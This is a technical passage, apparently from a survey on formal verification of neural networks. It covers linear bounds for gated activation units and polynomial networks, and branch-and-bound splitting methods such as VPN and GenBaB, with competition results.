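On each edge, v is a known number and only u varies. Suppose the lower plane is au + bv + c. The best plane with a given slope a comes from two one-variable problems:

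1. On the edge v = v_U, find m_U, the minimum of v_U SiLU(u) − au over the interval of u.
2. On the edge v = v_L, find m_L, the minimum of v_L SiLU(u) − au over the same interval.
3. Set b = (m_U − m_L)/(v_U − v_L) and c = m_U − b v_U.

Step 3 makes bv + c equal to m_U on one edge and m_L on the other. These are the greatest sound heights on those edges, so any other sound plane with the same slope a is no higher on either edge. Since both planes are linear in v, it is also no higher anywhere between the edges.

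In the example, take a = 1/2, the slope of the tangent at 0. On the edge v = 1, the function SiLU(u) − u/2 has its minimum at u = 0, so m_U = 0. On the edge v = −1, the function −SiLU(u) − u/2 decreases as u grows, so its minimum is at u = 2 and m_L = −1.762 − 1 = −2.762. Then b = 1.381 and c = −1.381. The two lower planes are

- two-step: 0.5u + 1.762v − 1.762
- one-step: 0.5u + 1.381v − 1.381

The one-step plane is higher than the two-step plane by 0.381(1 − v), which falls from 0.762 at v = −1 to zero at v = 1. The one-step plane is exact at (u, v) = (0, 1) and (2, −1).

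An upper plane uses maxima in place of the two minima. Since the interval for v is symmetric around zero, the upper plane here is −0.5u + 1.381v + 1.381.

GEGLU works the same way. On the same box, GELU(2) = 1.954, so the two-step plane from L2 is 0.5u + 1.954v − 1.954. The one-step plane with the same slope in u is 0.5u + 1.477v − 1.477.

### Where the two bounds coincide

The two-step plane from L2 is looser than necessary because its lower line, u/2, is far below the SiLU at u = 2. McCormick's formula uses the gate's largest value, 1.762, but the line is only 1 at that point. The difference, 0.762, is the gap on the edge v = −1.

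If the lower line is exact at u = 2, this loss disappears. The tangent at that point is 1.091u − 0.420, and L2 then gives 1.091u + 1.762v − 2.182. The one-step method with a slope of 1.091 produces the same plane.

The plane from L1, −0.677u − 0.269v − 0.677, also loses no tightness, since the one-step method with a slope of −0.677 gives the same plane. It uses the upper line, which is exact at both ends of the interval of u, and the plane is exact at three corners of the box. On this box, the two methods give the same plane for every slope from −0.677 to 0, because blends with these slopes use only the upper line. They differ for slopes between 0 and 1.091, where the two-step bound needs a tangent as its lower line.

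A slope outside the range from −0.677 to 1.091 is never useful, because the plane with the nearest slope in the range is at least as high everywhere on the box. This matches the rule Kern and colleagues proved for activations with one input.

The methods always coincide if the gate has no activation, because the unit is then a plain product uv and the one-step planes are the blends of the McCormick planes. Shazeer also tested this version, under the name bilinear layer.

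### Choosing the slope

The one-step bound has one number to tune per side, the slope a, while the two-step bound has two, a mixing weight and a tangent point. The one-step bound is no less accurate, because for every two-step plane, the one-step plane with the same slope is at least as high.

If the rest of the expression is known, there is an exact rule for a. Suppose back-substitution has reached

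SiLU(u)v + pu + qv.

Choosing a = −p cancels the terms in u and leaves (b + q)v + c. Its minimum over v is either m_U + q v_U or m_L + q v_L. These are the true minima of the whole expression on the two edges, and since the whole expression is linear in v, the smaller of them is its true minimum on the box. The rule therefore gives an exact bound for a single unit whose inputs can take any pair of values in the box.

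For the unit alone, p = 0, so the best slope is 0 and the bound is the exact minimum, −1.762. The one-step plane with a slope of 1/2 gives −3.262, so a one-step bound with a badly chosen slope can be worse than interval arithmetic.

The advantage over the two-step bound appears when the expression is low on both edges at once. For

SiLU(u)v − u/2 − 1.381v,

the rule gives a = 1/2, and the bound is −1.381, the true minimum. The two-step plane from L2 with the line u/2 gives −2.142. Tuning both the mixing weight and the tangent point raises the two-step bound to about −1.54, but no choice makes it exact. A verifier that had to prove this expression greater than −1.5 would succeed only with the one-step bound.

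In a network, p can still change while other operations pass their coefficients back, and many units affect the output together, so −p is a good starting point for gradient ascent on a. Any slope gives a sound plane because steps 1 to 3 recompute b and c.

### Computing the minima on the edges

When u stays within the convex range of the SiLU and v can have either sign, the two minima can be found without a search. One can choose a tangent point t instead of a slope and set a = v_U SiLU′(t), which puts the minimum on the edge v = v_U at u = t, as in the example with t = 0. On the edge v = v_L, the function is concave, so its minimum is at one end of the interval of u. If the slope is too small to match a tangent, as with a = 0 in the example, the minimum on the edge v = v_U is also at an end.

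For wider intervals, no formula gives the point where the derivative of the SiLU equals a given slope, because the derivative has no simple inverse. Kern and colleagues solve this one-variable problem in SLiR, a tool that accepts any slope and computes how far to shift the line. Before tuning starts, SLiR encloses activations like the SiLU between two piecewise linear functions. The minimum is then at one of finitely many known points, and the result is sound because the enclosure is sound.

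A gated unit could reuse this routine. On each edge, the function is the SiLU multiplied by a constant, so the verifier can use one enclosure for both edges and every unit in the layer. If v_L is negative, the minimum of v_L SiLU(u) − au is v_L times the maximum of SiLU(u) − (a/v_L)u. The verifier would call the routine twice per side for each unit, which should add little computation compared with a full back-substitution pass, though nobody seems to have measured it.

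### Do not split the SiLU into a product

The SiLU is itself a product, u times σ(u). A verifier without a rule for the SiLU can bound the sigmoid, use McCormick planes to bound its product with u, and then use another set of planes to bound the product of that result with v. A rule for the SiLU would avoid the first product, whose factors both depend on u.

In the example, σ(u) lies in [0.269, 0.881], so interval arithmetic puts uσ(u) in [−0.881, 1.762], although its true minimum is −0.269. The wider interval raises the gap at the centre of the box for g and v from 1.015 to 1.321, not counting error from the lines.

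Experiments by Kern and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot in practice. They tested image classifiers with ungated activations, including Swish, another name for the SiLU. α-CROWN has its own bounds for GELU but apparently breaks Swish into elementary operations. The table gives the number of images proved after tuning.

| Activation and data | α-CROWN | SLiR | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
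| Swish, MNIST | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Swish, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 23 | 61 |
| GELU, MNIST | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 21 | 60 |

On MNIST, the difference is 29 images for Swish but 5 for GELU. Three other methods that bound Swish directly verified between 74 and 76 of the same images without tuning. The decomposition, rather than another weakness of α-CROWN, therefore probably explains most of the difference.

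For a SwiGLU network, a direct bound on the SiLU is therefore the most urgent improvement. Moving from that to the one-step bound should help less, and only for units where the plane uses the lower SiLU line. The one-step bound is still worth implementing because it has fewer parameters to tune and is never worse at the same slope.

### What remains when the inputs are shared

In a real SwiGLU layer, u and v are both linear functions of the same vector z, and neither method uses this dependence. Suppose u = 0.5 + 1.5t and v = t for an input t in [−1, 1]. The box is the same as before, but no value of t gives the corner u = 2, v = −1.

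The unit's true minimum is now about −0.02, near t = −0.17. At t = 0, the pair (u, v) is halfway between the corners (2, −1) and (−1, 1), where the surface is at −1.762 and −0.269. Any lower plane that is sound on the whole box is therefore at most −1.015 at t = 0. No choice of slope can give a better bound than that, and neither can a solver that uses every sound plane at once. To get closer to −0.02, the verifier has to bound the unit as a function of t or split the interval of u or v.

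## Bounding polynomial layers and products of three or more factors

Unlike a gated layer, which multiplies two computed signals once, a polynomial network multiplies again at every layer, so its units are products of many factors. The four McCormick planes can still bound each multiplication in turn, but the intervals can widen quickly from layer to layer.

### The recursion

In the polynomial networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues verify, the first layer computes p₁ = W₁z from the input vector z, and each later layer computes

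p_n = (W_n z + 1) ⊙ p_{n−1}, for n = 2, …, N.

The output is a linear function of p_N. Each layer raises the degree of the polynomial by one, so the network has degree N.

No matrix mixes the hidden units between layers. Each unit is therefore a product of N linear functions of the input:

(w₁·z)(1 + w₂·z) … (1 + w_N·z).

A nested version multiplies p_{n−1} by a matrix before each elementwise product, and its units don't factor in this way. Designers also feed one polynomial network into another, which multiplies their degrees.

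### How the intervals grow

Let c_x and c_y be the centres of the intervals for x and y. Writing each factor as its centre plus a deviation shows that xy differs from c_x c_y by at most

|c_x| r_y + |c_y| r_x + r_x r_y.

In the running example, this is 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5, so the rule bounds the product within [−4, 6], while the exact range is [−3, 6].

Now take a unit whose three linear functions all have centre 1 and radius 0.1:

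1. The first layer has radius 0.1.
2. The second has radius 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21.
3. The third has radius 0.21 + 0.1 + 0.021 = 0.331.

If every linear function has centre 1 and radius r, the radius after N layers is (1 + r)^N − 1.

| r | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.331 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.375 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 255 |
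| 2 | 2 | 8 | 26 | 6,560 |

While Nr is well below 1, each layer adds about r to the radius. Once Nr passes 1, the radius grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Small changes to an image can reach this regime. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.026, r is about 1.

These intervals define the boxes for the McCormick planes. At r = 1, the exact interval after seven layers is [0, 128], so the planes for the multiplication in the eighth layer have a gap of 64 at the centre of the box.

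### Applying the four planes twice

To bound a product xyv of three factors:

1. Bound w = xy with its own planes and find its interval.
2. Write the four planes for wv.
3. In each plane, replace w by a lower or upper plane for xy, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

Suppose a gate v in [0, 1] multiplies the product w = xy from the running example. Since w lies in [−3, 6], the lower planes for wv are −3v and w + 6v − 6. Replacing w in the second plane with its lower bound −x + y + 1 gives xyv ≥ −x + y + 6v − 5.

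The four-corner test extends to any number of factors. The product minus a plane is linear in each factor separately, so its minimum and maximum are at corners of the box. For three factors, a plane is sound if and only if it is sound at all eight corners.

### When repeating the planes is exact

Luedtke and colleagues credit Ryoo and Sahinidis with proving that the repeated planes give the convex hull of the graph when every factor lies in [0, 1]. Rescaling extends this to intervals [0, u], where u can differ between factors.

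Luedtke and colleagues proved the same for intervals that are symmetric about zero. When all factors lie in [−1, 1], the relaxation is a polytope, and every factor and intermediate product is −1 or 1 at each of its corners. The planes are exact at these points, so all the corners lie on the graph.

Both results assume a solver that keeps all the planes. They also rarely apply to polynomial layers, where an interval such as [0.9, 1.1] neither starts at zero nor is centred at zero.

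Outside these cases the loss can be arbitrarily large. Let all three factors lie in [1, 3] and consider the point x = 2, y = 3, v = 1, where the product is 6. This point is on an edge of the box, so the convex hull allows only the value 6. Suppose the verifier multiplies y and v first. The planes give the exact value yv = 3 at this point, but the interval for yv over the whole box is [1, 9]. The planes for x times yv then allow any value from 4 to 8.

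If the intervals are [1, u], the corresponding range has width (u − 1)², which has no limit as u grows. (The paper prints u² − u, but its own two bounds differ by (u − 1)².)

The loss can also grow with the number of factors, even when the intervals stay fixed. In another example by Luedtke and colleagues, all n factors lie in [−2, 2] except the second-to-last, which lies in [0, 2]. At the point (2, …, 2, 0, 0, 2), the hull allows only 0 as the product's value, but the repeated planes allow everything from −2ⁿ to 2ⁿ.

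The loss is much smaller on narrow intervals. If the three factors lie in [1 − r, 1 + r], the calculation from the first example gives a range of width 4r²(1 − r), which is 0.036 for r = 0.1.

### The order of multiplication

The loss at (2, 3, 1) disappears if the verifier multiplies x and y first, because the planes are exact whenever one factor is at an end of its interval. Here y is at an end in the first multiplication and v in the second. The factor in the middle of its interval should therefore come early in the product.

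No single order is best at every point. By symmetry, each order is loose at two of the six points that arrange 1, 2 and 3 in some way. A single plane is exact at all six:

xyv ≥ 3x + 3y + 3v − 12.

This plane equals the product at six corners of the box and lies below it at (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3), so xyv − 3x − 3y − 3v is at least −12 on the box. The repeated planes give a lower bound of −14 or less in every order, even with a solver.

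*Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph of a Trilinear* (2025) compares the three orders on one box. The hull has a volume of 960, while the relaxations have volumes of 1,169.78, 1,180.95 and 1,184.00. Even the smallest relaxation is 22% larger than the hull, and the choice of order changes the volume by only about 1%.

Volume is an imperfect guide, as it was for choosing planes. *Quantifying Double McCormick* (2015) acknowledges that comparing relaxations by volume assumes every point of a relaxation is equally likely to be the optimum. Volume still seems useful in practice, since Speakman, Yu and Lee (2016) found in *Experimental validation of volume-based comparison for double-McCormick relaxations* that volume formulas accurately predicted which relaxations worked well on difficult cubic problems.

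When a polynomial has many terms, the order also determines which intermediate products the terms can share. *On the strength of recursive McCormick relaxations for binary polynomial optimization* (2022) notes that this order affects the size and quality of the relaxation. Finding the smallest relaxation is NP-hard, and a greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad, according to *Recursive McCormick Linearization of Multilinear Programs* (2022). In that paper's tests, optimizing the choice still reduced total solving time on problems without constraints, but preliminary tests with constraints showed less benefit.

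### Bounding three factors at once

A verifier can avoid choosing an order by using the convex hull of the three-factor product. *On Convex Relaxations of Quadrilinear Terms* (Cafieri, Lee and Liberti, 2009) lists the hull's planes, six on each side, for the case where two factors are non-negative and the third can change sign.

They also prove that replacing two successive two-factor steps with one three-factor step never loosens a relaxation. For four factors, (xyv)s is therefore at least as tight as ((xy)v)s, the grouping that optimization solvers traditionally used. The theorem does not determine whether (xyv)s or (xy)(vs) is tighter.

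Back-substitution doesn't need the full list of planes. For any slopes a, b and d, the best sound lower plane is ax + by + dv plus the smallest value of xyv − ax − by − dv at the eight corners. The verifier can tune the three slopes by gradient ascent, and the plane stays sound at every step. A product of k factors has 2^k corners, which is only 256 for k = 8.

This removes the error from repeating the planes, but it still treats the factors as independent, even though in a polynomial network they all depend on the same z.

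### VPN: making the whole function convex

VPN, the verifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, bounds the margin g directly as a polynomial in z. As described earlier, it makes g convex by adding c Σ_i (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i) with a large enough c. The difficulty is finding c, because it depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, throughout the region. VPN does this as follows:

1. Differentiate the recursion. For one hidden unit with gradient q_n and Hessian H_n, q_n = p_{n−1}w_n + (1 + w_n·z)q_{n−1} and H_n = q_{n−1}w_nᵀ + w_n q_{n−1}ᵀ + (1 + w_n·z)H_{n−1}. The starting values are q₁ = w₁ and H₁ = 0.
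2. Use interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the Hessian of g over the region.
3. Build a matrix from the centres of these intervals, and subtract from each diagonal entry the sum of the radii in its row. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at most that of any Hessian in the region.
4. Find the largest absolute eigenvalue ρ by the power method, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly. Set c = ρ/2.

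An STL-10 image has 27,648 inputs, so the Hessian has about 764 million entries. VPN computes the matrix–vector products from the recursion without storing this matrix. The work is proportional to the product of the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units.

At degree 2, each unit's Hessian is the constant matrix w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ, so steps 2 and 3 add no error. At degree 3 and above, the Hessian depends on z, and its intervals widen with each layer, much as the output intervals do.

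For a single product, this method has no advantage over the planes. The Hessian of xy has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so c = 1/2 and the gap at the centre of the box is (r_x² + r_y²)/2. In the running example this is 1.625, compared with 1.5 for the planes. A version of VPN with a separate c for each input reduces the gap to r_x r_y and gives the quadratic bound that Huang and colleagues derived. The method helps in a network because it adds the Hessians of all the units before computing c, which lets their curvatures cancel.

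The power method approaches ρ from below, so stopping early can make c too small. Gradient descent on the convex function stops slightly above the minimum, so the value it reaches is not a valid lower bound. The tangent plane at the stopping point gives a valid one, because a convex function never goes below its tangent plane.

### What splitting adds, and what VPN proved

If the lower bound is not positive, VPN halves the widest input interval and bounds both parts with the same c. It also runs gradient descent on the original g to look for a counterexample.

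Halving one input's interval reduces its contribution to the maximum error to a quarter of its previous value. With 784 inputs of equal width, one split removes only about 0.1% of the total error, so splitting mainly helps when the initial bound is almost tight enough.

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The earlier comparison showed VPN close to the upper limit on degree-4 MNIST and degree-2 CIFAR-10 networks. The table adds results for the degree-4 networks for larger images, giving the percentage of images proved robust and the average time. Interval arithmetic proved no images robust.

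| Data | ε | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 19.5 (2.2 s) | 45.5 (275 s) | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.5 (0.5 s) | 16.5 (224 s) | 30.5 |
| STL-10 | 1/255 | 14.7 (26 s) | 21.7 (2,481 s) | 21.9 |

VPN verifies far fewer images when the network's degree is higher. On a degree-5 MNIST network with 81 hidden units and ε = 0.015, it verified 88.0% of images, close to the limit of 91.1%. On two degree-8 networks, it verified 0.0% and 0.6%, although the limits were 80.2% and 91.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to interval errors that accumulate through the layers.

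Verification works better on smaller images. On STL-10 at ε = 1/255, a degree-4 network for full 96 × 96 inputs was proved robust on 4.8% of images, out of a possible 10.6%. A similar network for inputs reduced to 32 × 32 was proved robust on 17.9%, out of a possible 18.0%, and its accuracy was only about three points lower.

For degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units, the commercial solver Gurobi can find the exact minimum. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, VPN and Gurobi both settled every image, but VPN took 1 second on average and Gurobi took 250. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL-10. At larger radii, VPN left a few images undecided, up to 16 on MNIST, while Gurobi settled them all.

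### Solving for the exact distance

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) computes the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Its networks also output polynomials, but they use linear layers and raise each hidden value to a power d instead of using the recursion above.

Let ξ be the input, and let g be the score of its class minus the score of a competing class. The nearest point z with g(z) = 0 satisfies

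z − ξ + λ∇g(z) = 0 and g(z) = 0

for some number λ. With n inputs, this is a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. The method solves it by homotopy continuation:

1. Start from a simpler polynomial system whose solutions are known.
2. Change it gradually into the system to be solved, and follow every solution along the way. Each step predicts the next position from the tangent and corrects it with Newton's method.
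3. Keep the real solutions and take the smallest distance to ξ.
4. Repeat for each competing class. The network is robust at radius ε if every distance exceeds ε.

The system ignores all classes except the two being compared. This is exact if the predicted class at ξ is unique. If a third class had already overtaken the predicted class at the solution, the line from ξ to the solution would cross the third class's boundary at a smaller distance from ξ.

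The method also requires finitely many isolated solutions and a boundary whose gradient does not vanish at the nearest point. For networks with one hidden layer, almost all choices of weights satisfy both conditions. Numerical errors are a more practical concern, because if the solver loses the path to the nearest point, it overestimates the distance, which makes the result unsound.

The computation depends on the number of complex solutions, because the solver must follow these as well as the real ones. For one hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues prove that this number is

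d(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^{m−1}),

where m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. At d = 2 it is only 2m. At d = 3 it is 3(2^m − 1), which is 765 for m = 8 and about 3.2 billion for m = 30.

Adding layers increases the number of solutions further. With 8 inputs and two hidden layers of at least 8 units each, squaring at each layer gives 13,120 solutions. Narrow layers reduce this number.

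The experiments used 8 inputs, 2 classes and one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units. Each case took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds at d = 2 and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds at d = 3. Half of the 160 cases used networks trained to have a counterexample near the edge of the allowed region, and the method correctly rejected all 80. This tests soundness well, but only on very small networks.

### Choosing a method

The degree and the number of inputs largely decide which method is practical.

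| Problem | Inputs | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| Product of three or four factors inside a larger network | any number | tuned planes from the corner formula |
| Whole network of degree 2 or 3 | about 10 | exact distance |
| Whole network of degree 2 | thousands | VPN, then Gurobi if memory allows |
| Whole network of degree 3 to 5 | hundreds to thousands | DeepT-Fast, then VPN on the unproved images |
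| Whole network of degree 8 | hundreds | a smaller ε, or a retrained network of lower degree |

The exact distance is Euclidean, while VPN allows every input to change by up to ε. A Euclidean ball of radius R contains all such changes only if ε ≤ R/√n, so for 784 inputs the guarantee covers changes of up to R/28 per pixel.

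## When the proof fails: finding the loose product and splitting its factors

A lower bound can fall below zero because the property is false, because the planes are badly chosen, or because the boxes are too wide for any plane to work. Splitting helps most in the last case, but it takes the most computation, so a verifier should rule out the other two causes before splitting.

### Finding the cause

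1. Attack the network. Start from the input where the final linear bound is lowest, and from a few random inputs, and move each one downhill on the true margin. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and steps back into the region whenever it leaves. A negative margin anywhere means the property is false.
2. Tune the mixing weights. If the bound rises above zero, the planes were the problem.
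3. If it stays below zero, multiply r_x r_y for each product by the absolute value of its coefficient in the final expression. The products with the largest results are the first ones to split.

Two functions from earlier sections show all three cases: f = xy − x/2 − 2y on the running box, and h = xy − 3.5s with x = 2 + s and y = 0.5 + 1.5s.

| Property | True minimum | Bound with L1 | Bound with the best weight | Why the L1 proof fails |
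|---|---|---|---|---|
| f > −2 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 | false at x = 1, y = 2 |
| f > −3 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 | poor plane |
| h > 0 | 1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | wide box |

A failed attack does not prove that the property holds, and a counterexample still has to be checked. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the annual competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it without either being wrong. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof.

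The ranking in step 3 uses the error at the centre of the box, which is r_x r_y for every blend. Suppose the tuned bound is −0.3 and the network has three products:

| Product | Coefficient | r_x | r_y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

B matters least, even though it has by far the largest coefficient. Halving the interval of one factor tightens the bound by about 0.25 for C and 0.15 for A. Neither split is enough alone, but the two together probably are, though they create up to four subproblems.

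The score is only a rough guide. The worst input may be far from the centre of a box, and the score for a loose product in an early layer leaves out how much that product widens every later box. If all the scores are much smaller than the shortfall, the problem is probably in another operation, such as a softmax.

Ranking factors is better than ranking products, because one factor can belong to many products. In an attention layer with 64 value entries per head, each attention weight multiplies all 64. Splitting that weight halves the centre gap of all 64 products, so the weight's score should be the sum of the products' scores.

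### What one split gains

Halving one factor's interval halves the centre gap, and halving both quarters it. On the running box, the gap falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Halving both factors produces four boxes, and cutting x alone into four equal parts gives the same gap. The gap is a quarter of the box's area, so if the verifier splits the box into N equal boxes, each has a gap of 1.5/N no matter which factor it cuts. For a single product with independent factors, the choice between x and y therefore matters only for its effect on other operations that use them.

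Splitting helps a ReLU much more than a product. If we cut the ReLU's input interval at 0, the ReLU equals s on one side and 0 on the other, so linear bounds are exact on both halves. Splitting a product's factor only shrinks the gap in proportion to that factor's width, so the bounds never become exact.

A single split at x = 2 is still enough to prove h > 0, which no choice of planes could prove on the whole box. For x in [2, 3], the lower planes are −x + 2y + 2 and 2x + 3y − 6, and the weight α = 2/3 gives h ≥ 0.5. For x in [1, 2], α = 1/3 gives the same bound. Because the two halves need different weights, the verifier has to tune α separately on each half.

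### Splitting a factor or splitting the input

A verifier can also split the network's input range and recompute every bound that depends on it. In the earlier example, where x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t with t in [−1, 1], the best blend gave an upper bound of 2.5 on xy, but the true maximum is about 2.04.

| Equal parts of t | Centre gap in each part | Upper bound on xy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
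| 2 | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 2.125 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 2.0625 |

Cutting t narrows both factors at once, so the gap falls to a quarter each time the number of parts doubles.

Branch and bound can use parts of different sizes. Suppose the property is xy < 2.1. After the first cut, the half with t ≥ 0 has an upper bound of 1, so it needs no more cuts. The other half splits into [−1, −0.5], with a bound of 2.125, and [−0.5, 0], with a bound of 1.875. Only the first of these needs another cut, which lowers its bound to 2.0625. The proof ends with four parts instead of eight equal ones.

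Cutting x at 2 gives a weaker bound, 2.33 instead of 2.25. The condition x ≤ 2 implies t ≤ 0 and therefore y ≥ 0.5, but a verifier that updates only the interval of x keeps y in [−1, 2]. GenBaB, the framework by Shi and colleagues, does not recompute all the intervals for every subproblem because that would take too long.

The verifier can recover some of the lost information with a multiplier. On the half with x ≥ 2, the plane U1 equals 1 − t. Its maximum over the whole input range is 2, at t = −1, which lies outside this half. Since x − 2 is non-negative on this half, adding β(x − 2) to the upper bound keeps it sound for any β ≥ 0. This term equals βt, so β = 1 cancels the slope and lowers the bound from 2 to 1. GenBaB takes this technique from Wang and colleagues' work on ReLU networks, where gradient ascent tunes β together with the other parameters.

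Input splitting works best with few inputs. Li and colleagues use it for control systems, where a graphics card can process tens of thousands of subregions at once and rough bounds are enough when the subregions are tiny. It gains little on images, as with VPN. If 3,072 inputs contribute equally to x, halving the range of one input narrows the interval of x by only 0.016%, while splitting x itself halves the interval.

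Another option is to describe the region of reachable factor pairs more closely without creating subproblems. Zhu, He and Tawarmalani (2026) cover this region with small rectangular cells in *Axis-Aligned Relaxations for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*. They prove that the convex hull of the product over these cells depends only on the product's values at corner points. As the cells shrink, the relaxation converges to the convex hull over the true region.

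In the example, two cells cover every reachable pair: [1, 2] × [0.5, 2] and [2, 3] × [−1, 0.5]. The plane

(7/4)x + (7/6)y − 11/6

is at least xy at all the corners of both cells, so it is a sound upper bound on everything the network can produce. In terms of t it is the constant 2.25. Back-substitution with this one plane gives the same bound as splitting t in two, with no second subproblem.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on general optimization problems, not neural networks. On about 30% of 619 problems from a standard library, its bound was better than both Gurobi's initial bound and the bound from an improved version of the standard relaxation. The implementation handles functions of only a few variables, and finding the cells for each product in a large network could take a long time.

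### How GenBaB chooses a split

GenBaB works as follows:

1. Run tuned back-substitution on the whole problem. If it fails, keep the linear bounds, in terms of the network's input, for every neuron that might need a split.
2. Create a pool of subproblems. At first it contains only the original problem with its intermediate intervals.
3. Take a subproblem from the pool. The candidates for splitting are all neurons that feed at least one nonlinear operation.
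4. Look up a cutting point for each candidate in a precomputed table.
5. Estimate the final bound on both sides of each cut, and choose the neuron that promises the largest improvement.
6. Compute the actual bounds for the two new subproblems. Discard those with a positive bound and return the others to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the pool is empty or time runs out.

Step 3 deals with neurons rather than operations because one cut can tighten several operations at once, such as the tanh and the product that use an LSTM's cell state.

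For a curved function, the middle of the interval is often a poor place to split it. GenBaB measures looseness by the area between the upper and lower lines, and chooses the split point that minimizes the total area over the two resulting parts. It computes these points in advance for a fine grid of possible intervals and stores them in a table. During verification, it uses the nearest entry, or the midpoint if the table has none. If a neuron feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their looseness. Building the table took 761 seconds for the LSTM models and 746 seconds for the vision transformers, and is done only once per model.

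For a plain product, the table can only return the midpoint. The volume between one lower and one upper plane is (w_x w_y)²/2, so cutting w_x into w₁ and w₂ leaves a total volume of w_y²(w₁² + w₂²)/2. This is smallest when w₁ = w₂, where it is half the original volume. The table can return a different point only if the factor is also an input to something else.

Splitting away from the midpoint can give a tighter bound for a particular proof, because the planes are exact wherever a factor is at an end of its interval. In the example with t, splitting x at 7/6, where xy reaches its maximum, gives an upper bound of 2.26 instead of 2.33. A verifier could also try splitting at the value of x at the worst input found so far.

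GenBaB scores each candidate with an estimated bound, because computing the true bound for every candidate would take far too long. For each half, it rebuilds the linear bounds only for operations that use the candidate neuron and passes the stored coefficients through them. It then replaces the neuron with its saved bounds from step 1, skipping the layers in between. The estimate is the minimum of the resulting linear function.

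BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, also stops early but drops the linear terms instead of carrying them to the input. On a network with sine activations and layers of 100 neurons, tuned bounds without splitting verified 4 of 100 images. Splitting at midpoints with a generalized BaBSR raised this to 9, switching to the new score raised it to 56, and adding the table of cutting points raised it to 60. This network has no products, so the gains may not carry over to networks that have them.

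### Vision transformers and power grids

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. They used CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images for which a plain pass could prove robustness or an attack could find a counterexample. They also ran a version that splits only ReLUs. The upper limit in the last column comes from attacks.

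| Layers, heads | Tuned bounds, no splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | Splitting any operation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all of the gain from splitting comes from the ReLUs. Across the four models, the number of proofs rises from 22 without splitting to 235 with ReLU splits and 242 with all splits. Not all of the seven additional proofs are due to splitting products, because the full version also splits the inputs of exponentials, divisions, squares and square roots.

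This fits the earlier comparison of gaps, in which an unstable ReLU had a larger gap than a product at small radii.

The experiment measures what other splits add once ReLU splits are available. No version split only the products, so the results do not show that products are harmless. The perturbations were also small, and the models were shallow. A SwiGLU network has no ReLUs to split. Neither do the LSTMs described earlier, on which splitting verified only 2 to 5 more images.

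The power-grid benchmark ML4ACOPF shows a similar pattern. An attack refuted one of its 23 properties. Of the other 22, tuned bounds proved 16 and GenBaB proved all 22. When only ReLUs were split, choosing them with FSB, the default rule in α,β-CROWN, proved 18, and choosing them with GenBaB's score proved 21. The better choice of ReLUs therefore added three proofs, and allowing other splits added one more.

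When a network contains both ReLUs and products, it seems sensible to split the ReLUs first, and to split the products when their scores are high or all the remaining ReLUs are stable.

### Later competition results

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP again in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, a method added to the tool that year. It removes parts of a subproblem that are already proved and tightens the intermediate intervals after a split. This addresses the weakness above, where splitting x left the interval for y unchanged. For neural Lyapunov functions, Clip-and-Verify cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

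The 2026 competition had two relevant benchmarks. One contained 200 properties of two vision transformers, one with 2 layers and one with 3, and had a limit of 100 seconds per property. The other was a version of ML4ACOPF with 69 properties.

| Tool | Transformer properties proved | Power-grid properties proved | Power-grid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 60 | 6 |
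| PyRAT | 70 | 34 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 45 | 3 |
| n2v | 20 | 13 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the power-grid properties. SuperSimple, which tunes its bounds but does not split, proved 17 of them. Vibecheck came close to the winner on both benchmarks, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The table leaves out ACT, which proved all 200 transformer properties according to the official results. That would be a large advance over the next best tool, which proved 123. But ACT was much weaker on several benchmarks without products. On one set of ReLU image classifiers, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

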